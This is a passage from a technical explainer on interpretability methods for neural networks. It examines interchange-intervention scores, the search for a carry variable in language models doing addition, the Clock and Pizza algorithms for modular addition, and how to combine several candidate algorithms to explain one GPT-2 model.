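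To separate these directions, the experimenter also needs pairs that differ only in A. Swapping a genuine B feature between such inputs should have no effect. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how language models handle negation, uses controls for the same reason. It warns that one successful contrast doesn't identify the variable, because the features may encode the counterfactual's label or something else that correlates with it.

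The next table compares the candidates. Two columns give the score changes when the feature that differs goes from −1 to +1. The last column gives the correlation, over all 16 pairs, between the effect of the swap and the change in B.

| Feature swapped | IIA for "answer with B" | Score change, only B differs | Score change, only A differs | Correlation with change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert feature | 50% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
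| True B (90°) | 50% | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Learned direction (48.2°) | 87.5% | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Along the weights (6.3°) | 50% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.11 |
| True A (0°) | 50% | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |

The correlation is highest for the true feature because correlation depends on the pattern of the effects, not their size. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses a similar idea to search for an algorithm's variables in a network. For each variable and each candidate place in the network, the method records how the output changes over many swaps, then matches the two sets of patterns. It can rescale every pattern to the same length before matching, so a weak mechanism could match as well as a strong one. However, it then uses IIA to select and tune the final intervention, which would put a weak mechanism at a disadvantage again.

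### Inputs on which A is neutral

An experimenter can also look for inputs on which B decides the answer. Suppose A is 0 in 10% of the base inputs, while the counterfactuals are as before. On those inputs the score is $0.1B$, so swapping the true B feature always produces the predicted answer and IIA is 100%. An inert feature still scores 50%. Over all inputs, the true feature scores only

$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 50\% = 55\%,$$

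which would be easy to dismiss as chance. The learned direction scores 75% on the neutral inputs, because it also brings in the counterfactual's A, and about 86% overall. Selecting the neutral inputs therefore reverses the ranking.

This works only if A still varies in the counterfactuals. If A were 0 there too, the learned direction would also score 100%. Retraining on the neutral inputs might not help. With the current scores, the DAS loss on those inputs is 0.51 for the learned direction and 0.64 for the true feature, so training would still favor the learned direction, even though the true feature has perfect accuracy. If every score were ten times larger, the true feature would have the lower loss, at 0.31 compared with 0.89 for the learned direction.

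In practice, a researcher may not know what A is, so they can't tell when it is neutral. Li and colleagues look for suitable inputs automatically. They link two inputs if swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions, then search for large groups in which nearly all inputs are linked. They tested this on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each part is true half the time. One set of features scored about 0.78 as a representation of the final answer. The largest group consisted mainly of inputs where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, so the answer depends only on $o_3$. The features seem to have held $o_3$ rather than the answer. Features that held exactly $o_3$ would score 0.81 over all inputs, close to the observed score.

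A result found this way applies only to the inputs in the group. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which also searched for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm holds, limited its conclusions to that set. The group also has to contain different values of the variable. Li and colleagues applied their method to features meant to encode the language spoken in a city, which had an overall IIA of 14.3%. They found groups with an IIA of about 98%, but each consisted almost entirely of English-speaking cities or almost entirely of Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the feature between two English-speaking cities should not change the language, so a feature with no effect on the output would also have passed most of those tests.

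## The carried one in two-digit addition

In the two-feature network, we can tell which feature is B by simple arithmetic. We have no such check for a language model, so a low IIA can have several explanations that are hard to tell apart. One example is the carry in two-digit addition, which is among the causal variables in *MIB*, the benchmark that the "17+25" example comes from. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in two language models and found at best faint signs, although one of those models gets 96% of such sums right.

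### The tasks and the pairs

The causal-variable part of the benchmark has five tasks. Models add numbers of up to two digits, answer multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, answer school science questions in the same format, recall facts about cities, and complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For addition, Mueller and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. They phrased the sums in six ways, such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is:". Gemma-2 gets 65% of the sums right, so discarding pairs with a wrong answer removes far more pairs for Gemma-2 than for Llama.

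For each variable, the experiments tested the hidden vector at every layer and at a few positions, which in the addition prompts were the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. At each location, they compared five methods: swapping the whole vector, DAS, and trained masks over neurons, principal components and sparse-autoencoder features. DAS did best across the benchmark. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

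The multiple-choice tasks are useful for comparison because the method works well on them. The candidate algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. In one example, the base question says that salmon meat is pink and asks for its colour, with "pink" as option D. The counterfactual question labels its options E, Z, F and L, and "pink" is third. If the swap replaces the base's position with the counterfactual's, the algorithm outputs C, the third letter in the base. If it replaces the letter instead, the algorithm outputs F. Because these outputs differ, an experimenter can tell the two variables apart, and neither output is D, the answer the model would have given without the swap.

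The next table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The last column gives the approximate score of features that do nothing, worked out from the design of the pairs rather than taken from the benchmark.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Whole vector | Inert features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 29 (35) | 25 |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 35 (45) | 25 |
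| Position, colour questions | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 44 (77) | 33 |
| Position, colour questions | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 46 (68) | 33 |
| Position, colour questions | Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 49 (99) | 33 |
| Position, science questions | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 43 (74) | 33 |
| Position, science questions | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 47 (72) | 33 |
| Letter, colour questions | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 61 (100) | 0 |
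| Letter, colour questions | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 77 (100) | 0 |
| Letter, colour questions | Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 35 (99) | 0 |
| Letter, science questions | Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 63 (100) | 0 |
| Letter, science questions | Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 68 (100) | 0 |

Comparing the carry's best score of 65 with the 94 to 100 for the answer letter exaggerates the difference. The final hidden vector at the end of the prompt determines the next token, so copying the whole vector always copies the letter. This is why the whole vector scores 99 or 100 in its best layer, even though copying it doesn't isolate anything. DAS could also use half of all the directions in the hidden vector for the letter, compared with 16 for the carry.

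The position of the correct option is a fairer comparison, since DAS also had 16 directions there and still reached 84 to 100 in the best layer. Position also suits the test well because, with a fixed list of letters, a different position always means a different answer, so a model that uses this variable at all has to rely on it heavily.

### What a score of 65 is worth

Inert features pass the test on about half of the random pairs and fail it on all the pairs chosen to change the carry. The benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds, so inert features average about 25%.

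For some carry-changing pairs, copying the whole answer from one run into the other gives the same result as moving only the carry. When "17+75" takes its carry from "11+71", the predicted answer is 82, which is also the answer to 11+71, so a result of 82 doesn't show that only the carry moved. The benchmark's other published example, "27+64" with "21+60", has the same problem. The pair "17+25" and "30+47" does not, because copying the answer gives 77 and the algorithm predicts 32.

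If all the carry-changing pairs are like these examples, four kinds of feature would score roughly as follows.

| Feature swapped | Carry-changing pairs | Random pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert feature | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| True carry, too weak to change any answer | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| The whole answer | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| True carry that decides the tens digit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

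The detailed results for Llama look most like what copying the answer would produce. On the carry-changing pairs, the carry seemed to be at the last token in the middle layers, whether the test used DAS or the whole vector. This apparent success disappeared on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features probably held the tens digit of the answer, which also changes in the carry-changing pairs.

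Even the best score, 65, doesn't require a carry. The carry-changing pairs can supply at most 50 of those points, so the random pairs may have scored as little as 30%, whereas inert features would score 50% on them. The Gemma-2 scores leave little to explain. Masks did slightly better than DAS on that model, with best scores of 43 or 44, possibly because a mask can select any number of features.

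### Where the carry could be

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a non-linear form that no rotation can isolate. The search may also have been in the wrong place, or the carry may be one of many contributors to the answer and too weak to change it.

Of these explanations, looking in the wrong place seems the least likely, at least for Llama. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced arithmetic in Llama3-8B, a close relative of the benchmark's model. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on another prompt and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. They found that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the middle and late layers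 build up the answer. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier could read the answer from the hidden vector at that position, but not at earlier positions.

The benchmark's search covered every layer at the last position, where Llama does most of the computation, but it swapped only one hidden vector at a time. If several layers each compute something like a carry from the original numbers, replacing the result at one layer may have little effect, because later layers would still contribute their own.

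### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues also examined the individual neurons in those MLPs. They needed only 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on each arithmetic operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one active neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to whether the first number is even or falls in a certain interval. The researchers could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

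Each heuristic makes a small contribution. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model therefore still answered most of those prompts correctly. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same prompt did much more damage. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

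Llama's mistakes are consistent with this account. On prompts it got wrong, the associated heuristic neurons added slightly less on average to the logit of the correct answer than on prompts it got right. The prompts it got wrong had more of these neurons associated with them, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the mistakes.

Heuristics like these can add two numbers without computing a carry separately. Suppose that for "17+25" one group of neurons promotes results from 37 to 46 and another promotes results that end in 2. Only 42 meets both conditions, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with a given last digit. As long as the range is right, the network doesn't need a separate variable for whether 7 and 5 make 10 or more. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 using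 one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit.

A network of this kind would also reproduce the benchmark's odd pattern of success and failure. Copying the features for the approximate size from "11+71" into "17+75" moves the range to the low eighties and leaves the last digit at 2, so the output is 82, as the carry algorithm predicts. Copying the same features from "30+47" into "17+25" moves the range to the seventies, so the output is something like 72 instead of the 32 that the carry algorithm predicts.

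This makes it fairly likely that the carry algorithm is the wrong description of how Llama adds, but it doesn't rule out a carry mechanism with a small effect. A group of neurons that detects when the ones digits sum to 10 or more could be one heuristic among many, and swapping its output would then rarely change the answer. In that case, the carry algorithm would be the wrong description of the whole network, even though a carry mechanism contributes a little to its answers.

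Logits could distinguish features that have a weak effect on the carry from features that have none. Suppose an experimenter swaps the candidate features from "30+47" into "17+25" and the model still answers 42. If the logit for 32 has risen relative to 42, while those for 52 and 77 have not, the features probably contain information about the carry. A rise in 77 would suggest that the swap also transferred part of the answer to "30+47", and a rise in all three would suggest general damage. The benchmark's carry scores are all accuracies, so they can't distinguish these cases.

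The heuristics result may not apply here, for two reasons. Nikankin and colleagues defined the heuristic types by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. They also studied models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas Gemma-2 reads and writes one digit at a time. That is closer to how people add on paper, so Gemma-2 might work differently. We can't tell from its benchmark score, because inert features would score about the same.

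### Non-linear featurizers

If the network stores the carried one in a non-linear form, that would explain the low scores without requiring a different algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store them in a clearly non-linear way. But it notes that no example of a non-linear causal variable was known at the time in a pretrained large language model.

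*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an open competition in 2025 that let researchers try more flexible featurizers on the same benchmark. One team entered the part on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one applies the tanh function to the features, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other puts a small neural network before the tanh.

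Both versions did better than DAS on several variables. For facts about cities in Llama, the simpler version raised the best-layer score from 64 to 79 for a city's country, from 83 to 89 for its continent and from 70 to 79 for its language. Gains on the colour questions were smaller. The simpler version did not improve on ordinary DAS for the carry. It averaged 53 and scored 65 at its best layer, compared with 54 and 65 for ordinary DAS. The team submitted no carry result for the version with the extra network.

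This is weak evidence against a non-linear carry, because tanh is a very limited kind of non-linearity. It is also unclear whether the gains elsewhere came from non-linear features. According to Arad and colleagues, the extra network is active only during training. If the final test used a plain rotation, the network must have helped training find better directions. The simpler method did about as well, which also suggests that greater flexibility was not the main reason for the improvement.

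### When a flexible map proves too much

If a more powerful featurizer did give the carry a high score, that score would be hard to interpret. Llama gets all the retained sums right, as the theorem by Sutter and colleagues requires. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, some non-linear map would give the carry algorithm a perfect IIA on those sums. The same is true of any other addition algorithm that the network has room for, including ones that nobody believes Llama uses.

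Their experiments with language models show how easily this can happen. They tried to align Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters with a candidate algorithm for choosing which of two names completes a sentence. With a flexible map, they reached perfect IIA at every model size when the weights were still random. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

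The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including before training began. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only once training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. For this task, restricting the map to rotations made IIA a reasonable guide to whether the model had learned anything.

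Sutter and colleagues don't regard that as a general solution. A rotation works only if the network stores the variable along directions, an assumption that the test itself can't check. They see a parallel with an older debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from hidden vectors. A powerful probe can learn the concept instead of finding it in the network, and a weak one can miss a concept that is there. Researchers proposed several ways to balance these risks but never agreed on one.

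The same paper gives a good reply to the theorem. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but constructing it requires complete knowledge of the hidden vectors and the later layers. The paper calls this a form of extreme overfitting, and nothing guarantees that a researcher could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. For the carry, an experimenter could train the featurizer on some combinations of digits and test it on others, then repeat the procedure on a copy of Llama with random weights. A high score on the new combinations would be much stronger evidence if the random copy scored low.

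Using only linear maps doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that tie together causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. The maps responsible combined a rotation with a further linear step. Rotations alone were too limited to recover anything meaningful in the harder tasks, so the paper recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail and then checking carefully for false pathways. Even a single rotation can go wrong in a similar way. In the two-feature network, the direction DAS selected used A to imitate B.

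### Many algorithms for one network

Even without a flexible featurizer, IIA may fail to single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logical steps and tried assigning the steps to every possible group of neurons. They found 159 assignments with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

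They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85. Each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations.

The problem was worse in larger networks. Among networks with at least one perfect assignment, the median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so fewer algorithms might fit it than these results suggest, but nobody can run the exhaustive search needed to confirm this. Méloux and colleagues accept that small networks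 may be a poor guide to large ones, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size has to show why.

The researchers also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, it may not, and any assignment that passes the test could be enough. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether Llama carries the one, because they need to know which of several possible algorithms the model uses. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle this, since it may be simpler than another by only a single neuron. The researchers instead suggest stricter criteria, including a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. A researcher who omitted a weak carry mechanism from an account of addition would then have to show that removing it from the model makes no difference.

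When the search is thorough, failing the test should be strong evidence against an algorithm, because so many algorithms can pass. The search in the Boolean networks tried every group of neurons, but the search for the carry was far less thorough. DAS used 16 directions at a time, at one of two positions, and made a single pass through about 30,000 training pairs. Mueller and colleagues also say they did not exhaustively tune the settings for any of their methods.

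## Networks that mix several algorithms

Llama seems to add numbers using many heuristics at once, each contributing a little. In a model of that size, it is hard to work out how they combine. Networks trained on a single arithmetic task are easier to study because researchers can often write down formulas for what they compute. Even so, one candidate algorithm may not be enough to explain such a network. Some networks run several versions of an algorithm in parallel, and others seem to be partway between two stages of a calculation.

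### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to compute $a+b$ modulo 59. Each network turns the two input numbers into embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers, and outputs a logit, or score, for every possible answer $c$.

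The researchers applied principal component analysis to the embeddings. In many networks, the components came in pairs, and each pair arranged the 59 numbers in a circle:

$$E_a \approx (\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{59}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency, the number of times the point for $a$ goes around the circle as $a$ runs through all 59 numbers. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. The following analysis applies only to networks of this kind, which made up about a third of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments.

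The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described it in earlier work on the same task. Adding angles that are stored as coordinates requires multiplication. For two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the rule is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and here $\alpha$ is $w_k a$ and $\beta$ is $w_k b$.

The logit for each answer is then

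$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc} = \cos w_k(a+b-c),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead, which gives a point inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same modular sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both make 4, and their midpoints lie towards 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock, on opposite sides. The network therefore has to treat opposite points alike, which it can do with absolute values. Zhong and colleagues show that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, so a network can double the angle without multiplying anything. The logit becomes

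$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it causes problems when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the exact centre, so a single Pizza can't distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but many pairs are close to it.

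### Two measures

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it always combined the two positions in the same way. They used two measures to decide which algorithm each network had learned. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in each embedding:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a}, \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right),$$

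where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and $S$ is a sample of inputs and answers. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so both gradients are the same and the measure is 1. The Clock multiplies the embeddings together, so the gradients generally differ.

Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on $a-b$. With $L_{a,b}$ for that logit,

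$$q = \frac{\tfrac{1}{59}\sum_{d} \mathrm{std}_a\,(L_{a,a+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{a,b}\,(L_{a,b})}.$$

The numerator is the typical spread among pairs with the same difference $d$, and the denominator is the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference accounts for almost all of the spread, as in the Pizza algorithm. The network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 99% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while the ordinary transformer had 33% and 0.85. When the researchers kept one main circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

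The researchers then trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. Attention closer to ordinary favoured the Clock over the Pizza, and wider networks needed it to be closer still before they learned the Clock. Some networks fell between the two algorithms, which could mean that some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

### Several copies in one network

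Zhong and colleagues also tested each circle alone by removing all other components from the embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right. With its six largest components, which form three circles, it got 91.4%. Each copy of the Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circle, but which numbers are opposite depends on the circle's frequency, so the copies can compensate for one another's errors.

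This is a problem for interchange interventions, because each copy is a real part of the mechanism but may not be able to determine the answer by itself. Suppose a network adds the logits of three equally strong Clocks with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 (the frequencies are from the constant-attention network, but the rest of the example is made up). The base numbers add up to 30 and the counterfactual numbers to 55. If the candidate algorithm has a single variable for the sum, and an experimenter assigns it to the frequency-17 feature, the answer should be 55 after that feature is swapped. The logits are as follows.

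| Answer | Logit before the swap | Logit after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (base) | 3.00 | 2.29 |
| 55 (counterfactual) | −0.46 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 2.83 |

The network now answers 10, which is neither sum, because 10 fits all three circles fairly well. This counts as a failure under IIA, even though the swap moved the logits in the predicted direction, reducing the lead of 30 over 55 from 3.46 to 2.04. A candidate algorithm with one variable per circle would have predicted the answer 10 exactly. Researchers can therefore handle parallel copies by including them in the algorithm, if they already know the copies exist.

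The constant-attention network also had circles that contributed very little. Each of its three main Pizzas came with an "accompanying pizza", a second circle on which numbers that were nearly opposite become neighbours. The accompanying circles could in principle cover the main circles' weak spots. But removing all three lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, a loss of about ten of the 3,481 possible sums. By themselves they got 16.7% right. (The three main circles therefore did much better than the six largest components, possibly because those components didn't consist of exactly the same circles.)

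Zhong and colleagues suspect that the accompanying circles form early in training, when the main circles are still unreliable, and become much less important later. In another network, removing an accompanying circle 600 steps into training lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Such circles were still easy to see in the embeddings at the end of training, so a visible structure can be left over from a mechanism that once mattered more.

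### Are the Clock and the Pizza distinct?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute the division into two algorithms and argue that both are versions of a more general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine a number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are similar at that frequency, and adding the logits picks out the number that best fits all the sets.

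On this account, having several copies is central to the method. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies, each contributing at most 1 to a logit, have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other answer. They accept that networks can carry out the general method with quite different low-level circuits, so the Clock and the Pizza could still be two ways of doing the same thing.

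Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. Their argument starts from a formula that fits most neurons in the first layer after the attention step. Before its non-linearity, a neuron with frequency $f$ computes

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{59},$$

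where $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the whole group of neurons with that frequency depends on just two numbers, $\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b$. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, multiplied by 2. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the ordinary transformer that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and examined one group of neurons. Two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed the same disc as in a Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results for both kinds of attention.

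This is good evidence that the two kinds of network have mostly the same first layer. It is weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm, because a feature with little variance can still affect the output. According to the paper's appendix, some first-layer neurons in ordinary transformers also contain a term that depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum, which is the form the Clock requires. McCracken and colleagues had replaced first-layer neurons with fitted curves that omit this term, and in most training settings the networks kept their perfect accuracy. The term therefore seems to change few answers, if any, but it could still shift the logits without affecting accuracy.

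The 2023 measures also still distinguish the two groups to some extent. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the groups' distributions on each measure using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Between networks with constant and ordinary attention, it was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They describe the two groups as very close in the text, but in the accompanying table they label the result for gradient symmetricity a "very strong difference". But the groups overlap, so neither measure always separates them. The Clock and the Pizza are probably best seen as two ends of a range, with the trained networks closer to the Pizza end than the 2023 results suggested.

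McCracken and colleagues also found neurons that contributed little. In about a quarter of their runs, a few neurons responded to several related frequencies at once. In one network trained on modulus 91, removing a cluster of four such neurons hardly changed the accuracy.

### Three numbers in GPT-2 Small

The copies in a modular-addition network all compute the same sum, but a network can also hold different intermediate results at the same time. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes an experiment with GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned until it could add any three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from 1 to 10 without errors. Each of the seven candidate algorithms has one intermediate variable, which is either one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

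A swap distinguishes them. For example, the base could be 4 + 2 + 8, with the answer 14, and the counterfactual could be 7 + 9 + 3, with the answer 19.

| Intermediate variable | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $X$ | 7 + 2 + 8 = 17 |
| $Y$ | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| $Z$ | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $X+Y$ | 16 + 8 = 24 |
| $Y+Z$ | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| $X+Z$ | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| $X+Y+Z$ | 19 |

The researchers ran DAS separately for each variable at each of the model's 12 layers. They used the hidden vectors at all six prompt positions together (4,608 numbers) and assigned the variable a 256-dimensional subspace. This avoids one weakness of the search for the carry, which covered only one position at a time.

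Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the three separate numbers, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, DAS could find only the total. In the layers between, IIA for the single numbers and partial sums was intermediate and changed gradually. $X+Y$ scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use $X$, but not $Z$, at $Y$. The total had a perfect score at every layer, but this is not very informative, because copying enough of the hidden vectors always copies the final answer, as it did with the answer letter in the benchmark.

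### Assigning inputs to algorithms

The researchers explain the middle layers by proposing that the model holds different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several candidate algorithms into one that uses a different intermediate variable depending on the input. A combined algorithm might add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, add $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6, and otherwise specify only that the model produces the total.

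To find the groups of inputs, the method tries every swap using the features that DAS has already learned. It links the 1,000 inputs in a graph, much as Li and colleagues do, but it builds a separate graph for each candidate algorithm. The link between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. The average weight within a group is the IIA for that group.

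The experimenter chooses a minimum IIA, which the paper calls the faithfulness threshold. For each algorithm, the method ranks the inputs by how well connected they are and adds them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's IIA stays above the threshold. The algorithm with the largest group keeps it, and the method repeats the process with the inputs that are left. Inputs that no algorithm can explain go to the trivial algorithm, the one that stores only the total. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that do not end up there:

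$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

A higher threshold usually leaves more inputs unexplained. An experimenter can get perfect faithfulness by assigning every input to the trivial algorithm, or full strength by applying one algorithm to every input and accepting its errors. At layer 7 of the adding model, combinations explained more inputs than single algorithms when the threshold was between 90 and 100%. At 80%, the difference disappeared.

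The paper gives percentages for a second task, in which GPT-2 Small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". The task has 64 possible inputs, and the paper analyzes layer 10. With a threshold of 100%, a single algorithm explained at most half of the inputs. Combining the variable for X with the variable for X after its own "not" is applied raised this to 75%, and another combination reached 88%. With a threshold of 80%, every algorithm explained all the inputs, alone or combined.

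Features with no effect could achieve some of these percentages. On half of the 64 inputs, the value of X makes no difference to the answer, as in "X and Y" when Y is false. Swapping X between such inputs should change nothing, so an inert feature passes every test and explains 50% of the inputs. On the other half, a second inert feature passes whenever both inputs have the same value of its variable, which can add another 25%. Together, two inert features can explain 75% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. They can't reach 88% if each algorithm has only one group, so that result is better evidence. The 80% threshold is also low, because inert features would score about 75% over all inputs for most of the variables in this task.

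Inert features, which don't affect the answer, are much less likely to score well by accident on the addition task. Changing $X$ always changes the total, so inert features would match the algorithm for $X$ on only about 10% of pairs. The high scores on this task must therefore come from features that affect the answer.

### Small contributions on every input

The method works well if a mechanism determines the answer on some inputs and does nothing on others. An average IIA of 50% could then hide a group of inputs with an IIA of 100%, which the graph would show. But an intermediate IIA doesn't establish that the network treats inputs differently, because the network could also hold two quantities on every input and partly rely on each.

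A made-up adder shows how this could mislead. Suppose a network stores $P = X+Y$ but also keeps $X$ and $Y$ separately, and its answer is

$$0.6P + 0.4(X+Y) + Z,$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. The answer is always right on ordinary inputs. Now an experimenter replaces $P$ with a value that is larger by $D$. The candidate algorithm predicts that the answer will rise by $D$, but it rises by only $0.6D$ before rounding. The two agree if $D$ is −1, 0 or 1 and disagree otherwise, which gives an IIA of about 20% over random pairs.

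The largest group with perfect faithfulness is the 190 of the 1,000 inputs where $X+Y$ is 11 or 12. The network uses the partial sum in exactly the same way on every input, but someone applying the method would conclude that it uses the partial sum on only 19% of them. If the shares were reversed, with $P$ supplying 40% of the sum and the separate numbers 60%, the swap would agree with the algorithm only when $D$ is 0. The largest group would shrink to 100 inputs, the same as for an inert feature, although $P$ would still affect every answer before rounding.

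Lowering the faithfulness threshold wouldn't solve this, because it accepts more failed swaps without showing why they failed. Testing more inputs wouldn't help either, because the network has no group of inputs for which $P$ alone decides the answer. The unrounded output would show whether the feature is real or inert, because it rises by 0.4 for every unit of $D$ if the feature is real and stays the same if it is inert. GPT-2 Small chose from a list of possible totals in this experiment, so the equivalent check would be whether swapping $X+Y$ raises the logit of the predicted total on the pairs that count as failures.

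## Backup and spread-out components in a name-completion task

In the made-up adder, the separate copies of $X$ and $Y$ supply the same share of the answer whatever an experimenter does to $P$. In a language model, however, when an experimenter removes one component, others may change their output and make up for much of the loss. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 Small, on a task that the model does almost perfectly.

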